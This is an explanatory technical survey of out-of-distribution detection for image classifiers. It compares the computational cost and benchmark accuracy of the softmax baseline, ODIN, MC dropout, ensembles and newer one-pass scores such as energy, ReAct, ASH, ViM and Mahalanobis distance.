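# The run-time cost of out-of-distribution detectors: input pre-processing, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles against the softmax baseline

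## Out-of-distribution detection and how its cost is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike its training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Most research on OOD detection concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A detector works alongside the classifier and decides for each input whether to accept the classifier's answer.

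Detectors differ widely in the computation they need. The simplest uses a probability that the classifier has already produced. Three well-known alternatives need more computation. ODIN computes a gradient and runs the network again on a slightly altered input, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off, and a deep ensemble runs several separately trained networks. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much there is of it, relative to running the classifier alone, and on how much better the detector separates ID from OOD inputs.

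### Why a classifier needs a detector

A classifier has no output for "none of these". Its last layer produces one number per class, and the system returns the class with the largest number, whatever the picture shows. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a network trained on chest X-rays of healthy people and pneumonia patients. In a hospital, it will eventually receive X-rays of people with other diseases, and it will label each one as either healthy or pneumonia.

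A network can also give a wrong answer a high probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network for reading handwritten digits, when fed random noise, gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average.

A detector computes a score S(x), a single number for each input x, and compares it with a threshold λ. If high scores indicate ID inputs, the detector accepts x when S(x) ≥ λ and flags it otherwise. The response to a flag depends on the application. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, list requesting human intervention, moving towards a safe state and refusing to predict.

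In most benchmarks, an input counts as OOD when it belongs to none of the classifier's classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that covers about 40 detection methods, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. A picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but a blurry picture of a dog is not, because "dog" is one of the ten classes and the classifier should still recognise it.

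### The softmax baseline

The raw numbers that leave the last layer are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_C$ for C classes. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, and the softmax baseline, or maximum softmax probability (MSP), takes the largest of these as its score:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j(x)}}, \qquad S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \, p_i(x).$$

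Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs the logits (6, 1, 0) for one picture. Their exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 407.1, so the score is 403.4 / 407.1 = 0.99. For another picture, the logits are (2, 1.5, 1). Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 2.72, which sum to 14.59, so the score is 7.39 / 14.59 = 0.51. A threshold of 0.7 accepts the first picture and flags the second.

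The exponential makes the score sensitive to changes in the logits. If the first logit of the flat example rises from 2 to 4, the score jumps from 0.51 to 0.88 and the detector accepts the picture as ID. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute classifiers' high confidence on strange inputs to this property, and they warn against reading the softmax probability as a direct measure of confidence. But detection only requires the score to usually be lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, and in their experiments it was.

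### Measuring detection

Suppose that a test uses 1,000 ID pictures and 1,000 OOD pictures, and that the detector's scores fall into three bands.

| Score | ID pictures | OOD pictures |
|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 50 |
| Middle | 250 | 150 |
| Low | 50 | 800 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly drawn ID picture has a higher score than a randomly drawn OOD picture, with ties counting as half. It is 92% for the table. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. The AUROC needs no threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores.

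A working system needs a threshold, as Berger and colleagues point out, and FPR95 measures performance at a particular one. It is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, so lower is better. In this example, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID pictures accepts the high and middle bands. It also accepts 50 + 150 = 200 of the OOD pictures, so FPR95 is 20%.

That calculation treats ID as the positive class, as Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) did when they introduced ODIN in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD as the positive class. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs and then count the ID inputs flagged by mistake. In the table, this means flagging the middle and low bands, which hold 950 OOD pictures and 300 ID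 pictures, so "FPR95" for the same detector becomes 30%.

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complain that papers cite one another but switch between the two calculations without telling the reader. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses another name, FNR@95, for the quantity that Hendrycks and colleagues call FPR95. Papers still differ on which class is positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive, whereas *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID. In the following chapters, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. The choice of positive class does not affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

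Neither figure depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs flags about 500 ID inputs and at most 10 OOD inputs.

The choice of OOD test images matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Benchmarks sort them into near-OOD sets, which are hard to tell from the training data, and far-OOD sets, which are easy. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sort by content. The near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, show everyday objects much as CIFAR-10 does, while the far-OOD sets show digits, textures or whole scenes. Similarity of content is hard to judge for ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, so they sort its OOD sets by how difficult they had been for detectors, which makes the meaning of "near" slightly circular.

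A worse defect in some older ImageNet test sets is that many of their pictures contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from each of the common sets and found such objects in 59.5% of those from Places and 57.0% of those from Species. When a detector correctly accepts one of these pictures, it is counted as a false positive. This inflates FPR95 for every method, most of all for networks good enough to recognize the familiar object in the background.

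### Counting operations

The natural unit of run-time cost is the forward pass, one run of an input through the network to its outputs. Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Some authors count this pair as one multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), others as two floating-point operations (FLOPs). *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) works through the inner product of two lists of n numbers, which takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions. That makes 2n − 1 operations, or n if each multiply-add counts once. Some papers report multiply-adds under the name FLOPs, so readers can't tell from the name alone which count was used. The survey *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists this inconsistency among the limitations of FLOPs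 as a measure.

A ratio avoids the trouble. The relative cost k of a detector is

$$k = \frac{\text{computation to classify and score one input}}{\text{computation of one forward pass of the same classifier}}.$$

The factor of two cancels as long as the numerator and denominator use the same unit. The numerator includes the ordinary classification pass, so a detector that adds nothing has k = 1. Papers often report only what the detector adds, and k is then one more than their figure.

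For ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that ODIN adds 4,907 billion FLOPs per batch. This is 300% of the forward pass, so k = 4. Assuming the batch of 200 pictures that the paper uses for its timings, a forward pass takes about 8.2 billion FLOPs per picture, or 4.1 billion MACs. Mistakenly dividing a detector's FLOPs by a network's MACs would therefore double k. The softmax baseline adds 0.0006 billion FLOPs per batch, or 3,000 per picture (three for each class), so its k is 1.0000004.

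### Time, memory and energy

Anyone can reproduce an operation count without owning the hardware, but the count is a poor guide to waiting time. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that no single indicator of cost is enough, and that reporting only one can mislead readers even when the number is correct.

Latency is the time until the answer for an input is ready, and throughput is the number of inputs processed per second. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of a machine that processes a batch of 100 inputs in one second, which has a throughput of 100 per second and a latency of one second. Throughput is the inverse of latency only when a system processes inputs one at a time. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports such a case, in which the softmax baseline takes 5.88 milliseconds per image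 and processes 170 images per second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

Timings also depend on which steps they include. That measurement runs from the image encoder to the detector's output and leaves out data loading. The timings in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* begin after the network's forward pass and cover only the computation of the score. Both are legitimate, but a tenfold difference between two detectors in score computation may not show when the forward pass is included, because the forward pass takes up most of the time. Many papers give no timing at all. *COMBOOD* (2026), which proposes its own detector, remarks that inference time is often crucial in real applications and that research has largely neglected it.

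The permanent part of memory use is mostly the network's weights. A network with 25 million weights at four bytes each occupies 100 megabytes, and an ensemble of five such networks occupies 500. The temporary part consists of activations, the intermediate results of a pass. An ordinary forward pass can discard each layer's activations once the next layers have used them, but a backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back through the network, requires keeping many of them. A table of stored parameters omits this temporary memory. For example, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* correctly lists ODIN's persistent state as two numbers, eight bytes in all, but that figure excludes the activations that ODIN's gradient step must hold.

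Energy is power multiplied by time, and it is not exactly proportional to either the operation count or the latency. According to *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019), memory operations account for most of it. Two computations with the same arithmetic can therefore use different amounts of energy if one fetches the weights from memory more often.

Training and tuning are done once, so whether their computation matters depends on how long the system stays in use. Suppose that training one network takes the equivalent of 30 million forward passes (50,000 pictures, 200 rounds, and about three forward passes' worth of work per picture per round). An ensemble of five needs four additional networks, or 120 million passes. Spread over a billion classified pictures, this adds 0.12 of a pass per picture, which is small compared with the four extra passes at run time. Over a million pictures, it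 adds 120 passes per picture, and training accounts for nearly all of the extra computation. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that running models made up 80–90% of the machine-learning workload, which suggests that use on the larger scale was then more common in industry.

Tuning usually takes less computation. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's two settings from 210 combinations (10 temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes), using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset. The data is harder to get, because someone deploying a detector seldom has a sample of the OOD inputs it will receive.

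### Five passes in a row, or five in one batch

A computation's run time is its number of operations divided by the rate at which the processor actually performs them. *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) defines computational efficiency as the ratio of this rate to the processor's peak rate. On a processor with a peak rate of 20 trillion operations per second, the 8.2 billion operations of a ResNet-50 pass would take 0.4 milliseconds at full efficiency and 8 milliseconds at 5% efficiency.

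GPUs are often inefficient on small jobs because a single picture may not keep their thousands of arithmetic units busy. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) timed matrix multiplications of different sizes and found that small ones take nearly the same time whatever their operation count. Software also adds delays, and *The Framework Tax* (2023) identifies the overhead of deep-learning frameworks as one reason operation counts fail to predict real speed.

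Suppose a detector needs five forward passes per picture and runs on a GPU that processes any batch of one to eight pictures in 10 milliseconds. Running the passes one after another takes 50 milliseconds, five times as long as plain classification. Sending five copies of the picture through as one batch takes 10 milliseconds, no longer than plain classification, although the arithmetic is the same and k = 5 in both cases.

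On real hardware, the time for a batch rises gradually as spare capacity runs out, with no such sharp limit. Spare capacity matters more when a detector needs more passes. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes a detector that makes several copies of the input, adds random noise to each, scores them and combines the scores. With 25 copies, the number in one of the paper's illustrations, k is about 25. The copies can be scored independently, so all 25 can go into one batch, and latency can grow by much less than 25-fold if the GPU has enough spare capacity.

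Batched passes use capacity that would otherwise be idle, and a busy server has none. Suppose the GPU in the example receives a steady stream of pictures and processes them eight at a time, classifying 800 per second. If each picture instead takes up five places in a batch, throughput falls to 160 pictures per second, and the operator needs five times as many GPUs for the same traffic. In *AP-OOD* (2026), a study of OOD detection for text models, the processor is loaded and the transformer's running time grows in proportion to the batch size. Measured latency is therefore the better guide for a system that handles one input at a time on a half-idle GPU, and k is the better guide for one that runs at full load.

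Batching is also not available to every detector. The T passes of MC dropout use the same weights and do not depend on one another, so they can share a batch, and the GPU then fetches each weight once for all of them. The members of an ensemble are independent too, but each has its own weights, so running them in parallel takes either a GPU with room for all of them or several GPUs. ODIN computes the gradient with respect to the input and then makes a second forward pass, as Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) note in *Gradient Short-Circuit*. The second pass cannot start until the gradient is ready.

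### Nominal costs

The table compares how much computation each detector needs, based only on operation counts. The range for ODIN reflects different ways of counting the backward pass. MC dropout is listed as "up to" T because layers before the first dropout layer produce the same result on every pass and need to run only once.

| Detector | Work per input | Nominal k | Can the steps run at the same time? | Sets of weights in memory |
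|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | One forward pass | About 1 | Single pass | 1 |
| ODIN | Forward pass, backward pass, second forward pass | About 3 to 4 | No | 1 |
| MC dropout | T forward passes through one network | Up to T | Yes, as one batch | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | One forward pass through each of M equal networks | M | Yes, with enough memory or several GPUs | M |

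## Detectors that need one forward pass: the softmax baseline and its successors

Since 2016, researchers have proposed many scores that start from a single forward pass, as the softmax baseline does. Some use the logits differently, some change the network's internal values before the last layer, and some compare those values with stored training data. Like the baseline, these scores are alternatives to detectors that need extra passes.

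### The original study of the softmax baseline

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary image, text and speech classifiers, with no changes to help detection, and measured how well the largest softmax probability separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They used 40-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a small three-layer network for the handwritten digits in MNIST. The table gives some of their image results.

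| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC (%) | Mean top probability on OOD inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 85 | 92 |

The digit classifier gave its predicted class an average probability of 86% on handwritten characters that belonged to none of its classes. The AUROC was still 96%, because most real digits received probabilities even closer to 100%. A plausible reason for the gap is that the usual loss rewards a network for raising the probability of the correct class on its training images, but not for raising probabilities on other inputs.

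The softmax baseline's score also separated correct answers from mistakes on ID images, with an AUROC of 97% for MNIST, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100. A low score can therefore mean either that the input is unfamiliar or that it is familiar but hard to classify.

In Hendrycks and Gimpel's text experiments, the AUROC depended heavily on the OOD inputs. A film-review classifier separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. The AUROC was 75% for a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup subjects and tested on five others, and 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, which are close in style to newspapers.

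### High confidence far from the training data

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) summarises a 2019 theoretical result by Hein and colleagues that networks with ReLU activations can give OOD inputs arbitrarily high softmax confidence. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Most ResNet image classifiers use it.

The reason is geometric. Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) within each one. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t. Beyond some value of t, the input stays in one region for good, and each logit is then a straight line in t:

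$$z_i(tx) = a_i t + b_i.$$

If one class has the steepest slope, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1. Suppose the slopes are 0.3, 0.1 and 0 and the constants are zero. At t = 1, the top probability is 0.39. At t = 10, the logits are (3, 1, 0) and the top probability is 0.84. At t = 100, it differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion.

Real images have a limited range of pixel values and cannot be scaled up indefinitely, so the argument does not predict how often ordinary OOD photographs receive high confidence. It does show that distance from the training data does not guarantee a low score. Scores based on the size of the logits have the same weakness, since the largest logit also grows with t whenever its slope is positive.

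### Reading the logits differently

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant τ, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$S_{\tau}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j(x)/\tau}}.$$

Temperature scaling was originally used for calibration, which means making the probabilities match the observed rate of correct answers, and developers choose τ on held-out ID data. It can change the order of the scores only when there are more than two classes. Suppose one picture has logits (6, 5, 0) and another has logits (6, 4, 4). At τ = 1, their scores are 0.73 and 0.79, so the second picture looks more familiar. At τ = 10, the scores are 0.41 and 0.38, and the order is reversed. This happens because a higher temperature gives more weight to classes far behind the top class, such as the third class in the first picture.

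The maximum logit score leaves out the softmax altogether:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_i z_i(x).$$

The argument for it concerns datasets with many similar classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) recount the hypothesis behind its 2019 proposal in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. A classifier with many dog breeds may recognise a dog easily but divide the probability among several breeds, so the softmax baseline flags an ordinary dog as out-of-distribution.

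The energy score, proposed in 2020, combines all the logits. Shah gives the formula for the free energy, which is low for familiar inputs. Reversing its sign gives a score that is high for them:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i(x)/\tau}.$$

With τ = 1, the three scores are related by a simple identity:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{logit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

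The softmax baseline therefore keeps only the difference between the other two scores and discards their overall level. Suppose a dog picture has logits (12, 12, 0), where the first two classes are similar breeds, and an unfamiliar object has logits (3, 0, 0).

| Score | Dog, two likely breeds | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Maximum logit | 12 | 3 |
| Energy, τ = 1 | 12.69 | 3.09 |

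The softmax baseline ranks the unfamiliar object above the dog, while the maximum logit and the energy score rank them correctly. These two scores have similar values because the energy score with τ = 1 is never below the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log C, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 classes. All three scores need a few operations per class, so k stays at about 1.

### Editing the activations

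The last layer of a classifier computes the logits from a feature vector h, the output of the layer before it:

$$z = Wh + b.$$

In ResNet-50, h has 2,048 entries, and W is a matrix with one row per class. ReAct, from 2021, limits every entry of h to a ceiling c and then computes new logits:

$$h'_j = \min(h_j, c), \qquad z' = Wh' + b.$$

The detector usually takes the energy score of z′. The idea is that some OOD inputs produce a few extremely large activations, which raise the logits and make the input look like ID data. A suitable ceiling c limits these activations and leaves most ID activations unchanged. Developers set c from ID data, for example at the 90th percentile of its activations.

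ASH (activation shaping, 2022) ranks each input's activations, sets the smallest to zero and adjusts the rest. One version, ASH-B, gives all the remaining activations the same value, chosen to preserve the original total. Another, ASH-S, multiplies the remaining activations by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the totals before and after pruning.

The activations (5, 1, 0.6, 0.4), for example, add up to 7. With a ceiling of 2, ReAct changes them to (2, 1, 0.6, 0.4). If ASH keeps the largest two, ASH-B produces (3.5, 3.5, 0, 0), while ASH-S multiplies those two by exp(7/6) = 3.21 to produce (16.1, 3.2, 0, 0). Because ReAct reduces the largest activation and ASH-S enlarges it, the two methods can give very different results on the same network.

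Only the detector uses the edited activations, and the system can still predict the class from the original logits. Doing both requires running the last layer twice, which adds about 4.1 million FLOPs for ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, or 0.05% of a forward pass.

### Comparing features with the training data

The methods described so far need at most a threshold from the training data. Other detectors store a description of the training features and measure how far a new feature vector lies from them.

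Nearest-neighbour detection stores the feature vector of every training picture. It rescales each vector to length one, computes the distance from the new vector to all the stored ones, and uses the distance to the r-th closest as its score:

$$S_{\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert u(x) - u_{(r)} \rVert, \qquad u(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}.$$

Mahalanobis distance summarises each class by its mean feature vector μ_c, together with one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The covariance describes how widely the features vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training data varies little:

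$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The detector that introduced the Mahalanobis distance score in 2018 could also perturb the input as ODIN does, but computing the distance alone needs no gradient. A later variant, MDS++, rescales the feature vectors to length one before computing the distance. Another, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian distribution fitted to all the training data.

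ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the features with the logits. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most, and it measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside them. It turns the length of that residual into the logit of an extra class, which stands for "none of these":

$$z_0 = \alpha \lVert R^{\top}(h-o) \rVert, \qquad S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = 1 - \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0}+\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i}}.$$

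Here R is a matrix of the remaining directions, o is an origin for the feature space, and α brings the residual to the same scale as the ordinary logits. An input scores low if its residual is large or its logits are small.

### The cost of stored statistics

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, the 2026 paper cited for ODIN's costs in the previous chapter, reports the added computation and stored state of several detectors for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Three of them adapt to the test inputs as they arrive. RTL fits a linear relation between scores and features in each batch. OODD keeps a dictionary of features and updates its OOD part. DART, the paper's own method, tracks one average feature vector for ID inputs and one for OOD inputs at each of several layers.

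| Detector | Added computation (% of one forward pass) | k | Stored state (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | Under 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0 |
| DART | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| ViM | 0.06 | 1.00 | 8.6 |
| RTL | 3.60 | 1.04 | 16.8 |
| OODD | 32.19 | 1.32 | 5,266 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.17 | 1.64 | 10,495 |
| MDS++ | 112.61 | 2.13 | 25.0 |

All seven detectors run the network once, but MDS++ takes more computation than running the network twice. The number of passes is therefore an incomplete measure of how much computation a detector needs.

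The nearest-neighbour figures follow from the size of the training set. ImageNet-1K has 1,281,167 training images. At 2,048 numbers each, their features come to 2.6 billion numbers, or 10.5 gigabytes. Comparing a new vector with all the stored vectors takes 5.2 billion FLOPs, against about 8.2 billion to run the network. The stored features take up roughly a hundred times as much memory as ResNet-50's weights, and about twenty times as much as an ensemble of five ResNet-50s. Both computation and memory shrink in proportion if the detector stores features for fewer images. With one image in a hundred, the search would add 0.64% to the network's computation and the features would occupy 105 megabytes, although accuracy might suffer.

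The cost of MDS++ comes from the way that the paper evaluates it. Its stored state is modest, with 1,000 class means and one matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers. But the computation goes through the classes one at a time, and multiplying by the full matrix for each of 1,000 classes takes 8.4 billion FLOPs, most of the 9.2 billion that the method adds per picture. Ordinary algebra avoids the repetition. If Σ⁻¹ = AᵀA, then

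$$(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) = \lVert Ah - A\mu_c \rVert^2.$$

The vectors Aμ_c do not depend on the input, so the developer can compute them in advance. Each new picture then requires one multiplication by A and 1,000 vector comparisons, about 12.5 million FLOPs in total. This is 0.15% of a forward pass instead of 113%, and the scores are the same up to rounding error. A fair comparison with an ensemble should use this more efficient implementation.

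Operation counts can also understate run time. Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors in OpenOOD v1.5 on batches of 200 ImageNet images, from the arrival of the batch to the output of the scores. The softmax baseline, maximum logit and ReAct added little to the forward pass. Zhang and colleagues list ASH and nearest neighbours among the methods that could increase the time by orders of magnitude. ASH adds hardly any arithmetic, so a likely cause is that it ranks the activations for every image. Ranking consists of comparisons and memory movement, and its speed depends heavily on the software. Zhang and colleagues also warn that methods that store representations of training samples are vulnerable to privacy attacks, which matters if the training data is medical or personal.

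### Detection accuracy in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 is the widest comparison of one-pass scores under common rules. Zhang and colleagues built four benchmarks in 2023, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet as ID data. For the three smaller ones, they trained a ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used one public ResNet-50 with 76.18% classification accuracy. Every post-hoc score in a benchmark uses the same trained networks, so differences in AUROC come from the score alone.

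The near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images in 980 categories, and NINCO, a hand-checked set of 5,879. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings that gave each detector the best AUROC on separate validation images, whereas earlier papers often chose them on the OOD test data. For ImageNet-1K, the validation images come from the same collection as OpenImage-O, so results on that test set may slightly favour detectors that have settings to tune.

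| Score | ImageNet-1K near-OOD | ImageNet-1K far-OOD | CIFAR-10 near-OOD | CIFAR-10 far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 76.02 | 85.23 | 88.03 | 90.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 77.14 | 87.56 | 88.09 | 90.97 |
| Maximum logit | 76.46 | 89.57 | 87.52 | 91.10 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 | 87.58 | 91.21 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 | 87.11 | 90.42 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 75.27 | 78.49 |
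| Nearest neighbours | 71.10 | 90.18 | 90.64 | 92.96 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 | 88.68 | 93.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.44 | 74.25 | 84.20 | 89.72 |

On ImageNet-1K, ASH improves far-OOD AUROC by 10.5 percentage points over the softmax baseline, reducing the share of ID–OOD pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 15% to about 4%. On near-OOD images, ASH improves AUROC by only 2.2 points and still misorders 22% of pairs, while Energy does slightly worse than the baseline.

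The ranking changes on CIFAR-10. ASH scores more than 12 points below the softmax baseline on both groups. ReAct scores less than a point below it, which could be chance, because its far-OOD result varied by 1.4 points across the three training runs. Nearest neighbours has the best near-OOD result, although it was the weakest of the non-Mahalanobis scores on ImageNet near-OOD pictures. It also needs less memory on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million.

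The best score also depends on the type of network. ReAct and ASH were the two best scores for ResNet-50, but both did much worse on vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Relative Mahalanobis distance worked better on the transformers. Developers therefore have to test a score on their own network before relying on it.

Some of the largest improvements come from training. AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of randomly distorted copies of each picture, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet-1K from 78.17% to 82.16%, the best figure in the study. It raised the softmax baseline from 76.02% to 77.49%. AugMix changes only training, so k stays the same at run time.

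### The gains on cleaner test pictures

A far-OOD picture often differs from the training data in style as well as content. A texture photograph, for example, shows no ordinary ImageNet object and also has an unusual composition, so a detector could flag it by reacting to the composition alone. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) set out to separate differences in style from differences in content.

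They took new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from, so that the pictures would share its sources and style. They then removed every class above or below an ImageNet-1K class in the category tree. "Frozen dessert", for example, was removed because it includes "ice cream". They also removed all categories of living things, where the tree is unreliable, and classes that people cannot tell apart by eye, such as violin and viola. After 20 hours of selecting classes by hand and a six-hour review, 31,807 pictures in 637 classes remained.

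Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, on their new dataset and on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source than ImageNet.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 |
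| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 |

ASH-B beats the softmax baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. The best detector on ImageNet-OOD, which uses the cosine similarity between the features and each class's weights, beats the baseline by only 0.9 points.

Yang and colleagues also found direct evidence that the newer scores react to style. They zoomed in on an ImageNet picture of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised it with a probability of 98%, which ranked it above 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. Under ViM and ReAct, its rank fell from above 99% of those pictures to above about 61%. In another test, they applied the scores to networks with random weights, which have no training distribution. The scores consistently separated blurred pictures from normal ones, although they should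 have performed at chance.

These results have limits. Yang and colleagues used the settings recommended by each method's inventors for all 13 networks, and ReAct may have done poorly because its ceiling did not suit some of them. In OpenOOD v1.5, where the settings were tuned for ResNet-50, ReAct beat the baseline. ImageNet-OOD also contains no living things, while a deployed classifier will meet unfamiliar plants and animals. Still, both this study and the near-OOD column of OpenOOD v1.5 show that newer one-pass scores improve only slightly on the baseline when new objects look like ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their large gains occur on pictures that also look different.

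Whether those gains are useful depends on the detector's purpose. A system that collects examples of new classes needs to find unfamiliar objects, while one that must avoid acting on wrong answers also needs to flag ID pictures that it has misclassified. When Yang and colleagues counted misclassified pictures as inputs to flag, the softmax baseline beat every other score, with an AUROC of 86.9% on ImageNet-OOD, against 84.1% for maximum logit. Maximum logit had gained its small advantage in new-class detection by giving misclassified ImageNet pictures higher scores, and it ranked the new objects almost exactly as the baseline did.

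### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has confirmed that no one-pass score is best in every setting. In 2026, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared detectors on convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using four ID datasets of up to 200 classes. Their main measures track how many accepted answers are wrong as the detector's threshold changes. Scores based on probabilities, including the softmax baseline, were best at finding misclassified ID pictures. Under stronger shifts, scores that use the geometry of the features did better on convolutional networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also describe OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 medical benchmark with 14 datasets and 24 post-hoc methods. On it, feature-based scores beat probability-based ones in most scenarios, and several methods that work on everyday photographs failed.

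*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* tested the scores on RegNetY-16GF, a larger convolutional network, with ImageNet as the ID data and five OOD sets. The softmax baseline reached an average AUROC of 86.94%, ahead of energy (85.52%) and ASH (85.77%). MDS++ reached 90.48% and relative Mahalanobis distance 91.03%, so these successors to plain Mahalanobis distance do not share its weakness on ImageNet. Energy did better than the baseline on FPR95, at 38.25% against 44.64%. Two of the five OOD sets show scenes, which often contain ImageNet objects, so the absolute figures should be read with some caution.

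The same study then added noise, blur and other strong corruptions to both ID and OOD pictures. The softmax baseline fell to 72.81% and energy to 76.15%. Nearest neighbours fell to 37.77% and ViM to 30.28%, well below chance, so they usually rated a corrupted familiar object as stranger than a corrupted unfamiliar one. Both methods rely on stored statistics of clean pictures, which become misleading when conditions change.

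DART had the best average AUROC on the clean images, 96.13%, and added almost no computation. But its advantage depends on processing many test inputs together, and the main tests used batches with equal numbers of ID and OOD images. In a separate test with ResNet-50, the AUROC fell from 96.46% to 70.31% when 90% of each batch was ID. Starting with five balanced batches and updating more slowly restored it to 96.21%, but an operator who rarely encounters OOD inputs may have no balanced batches to start with.

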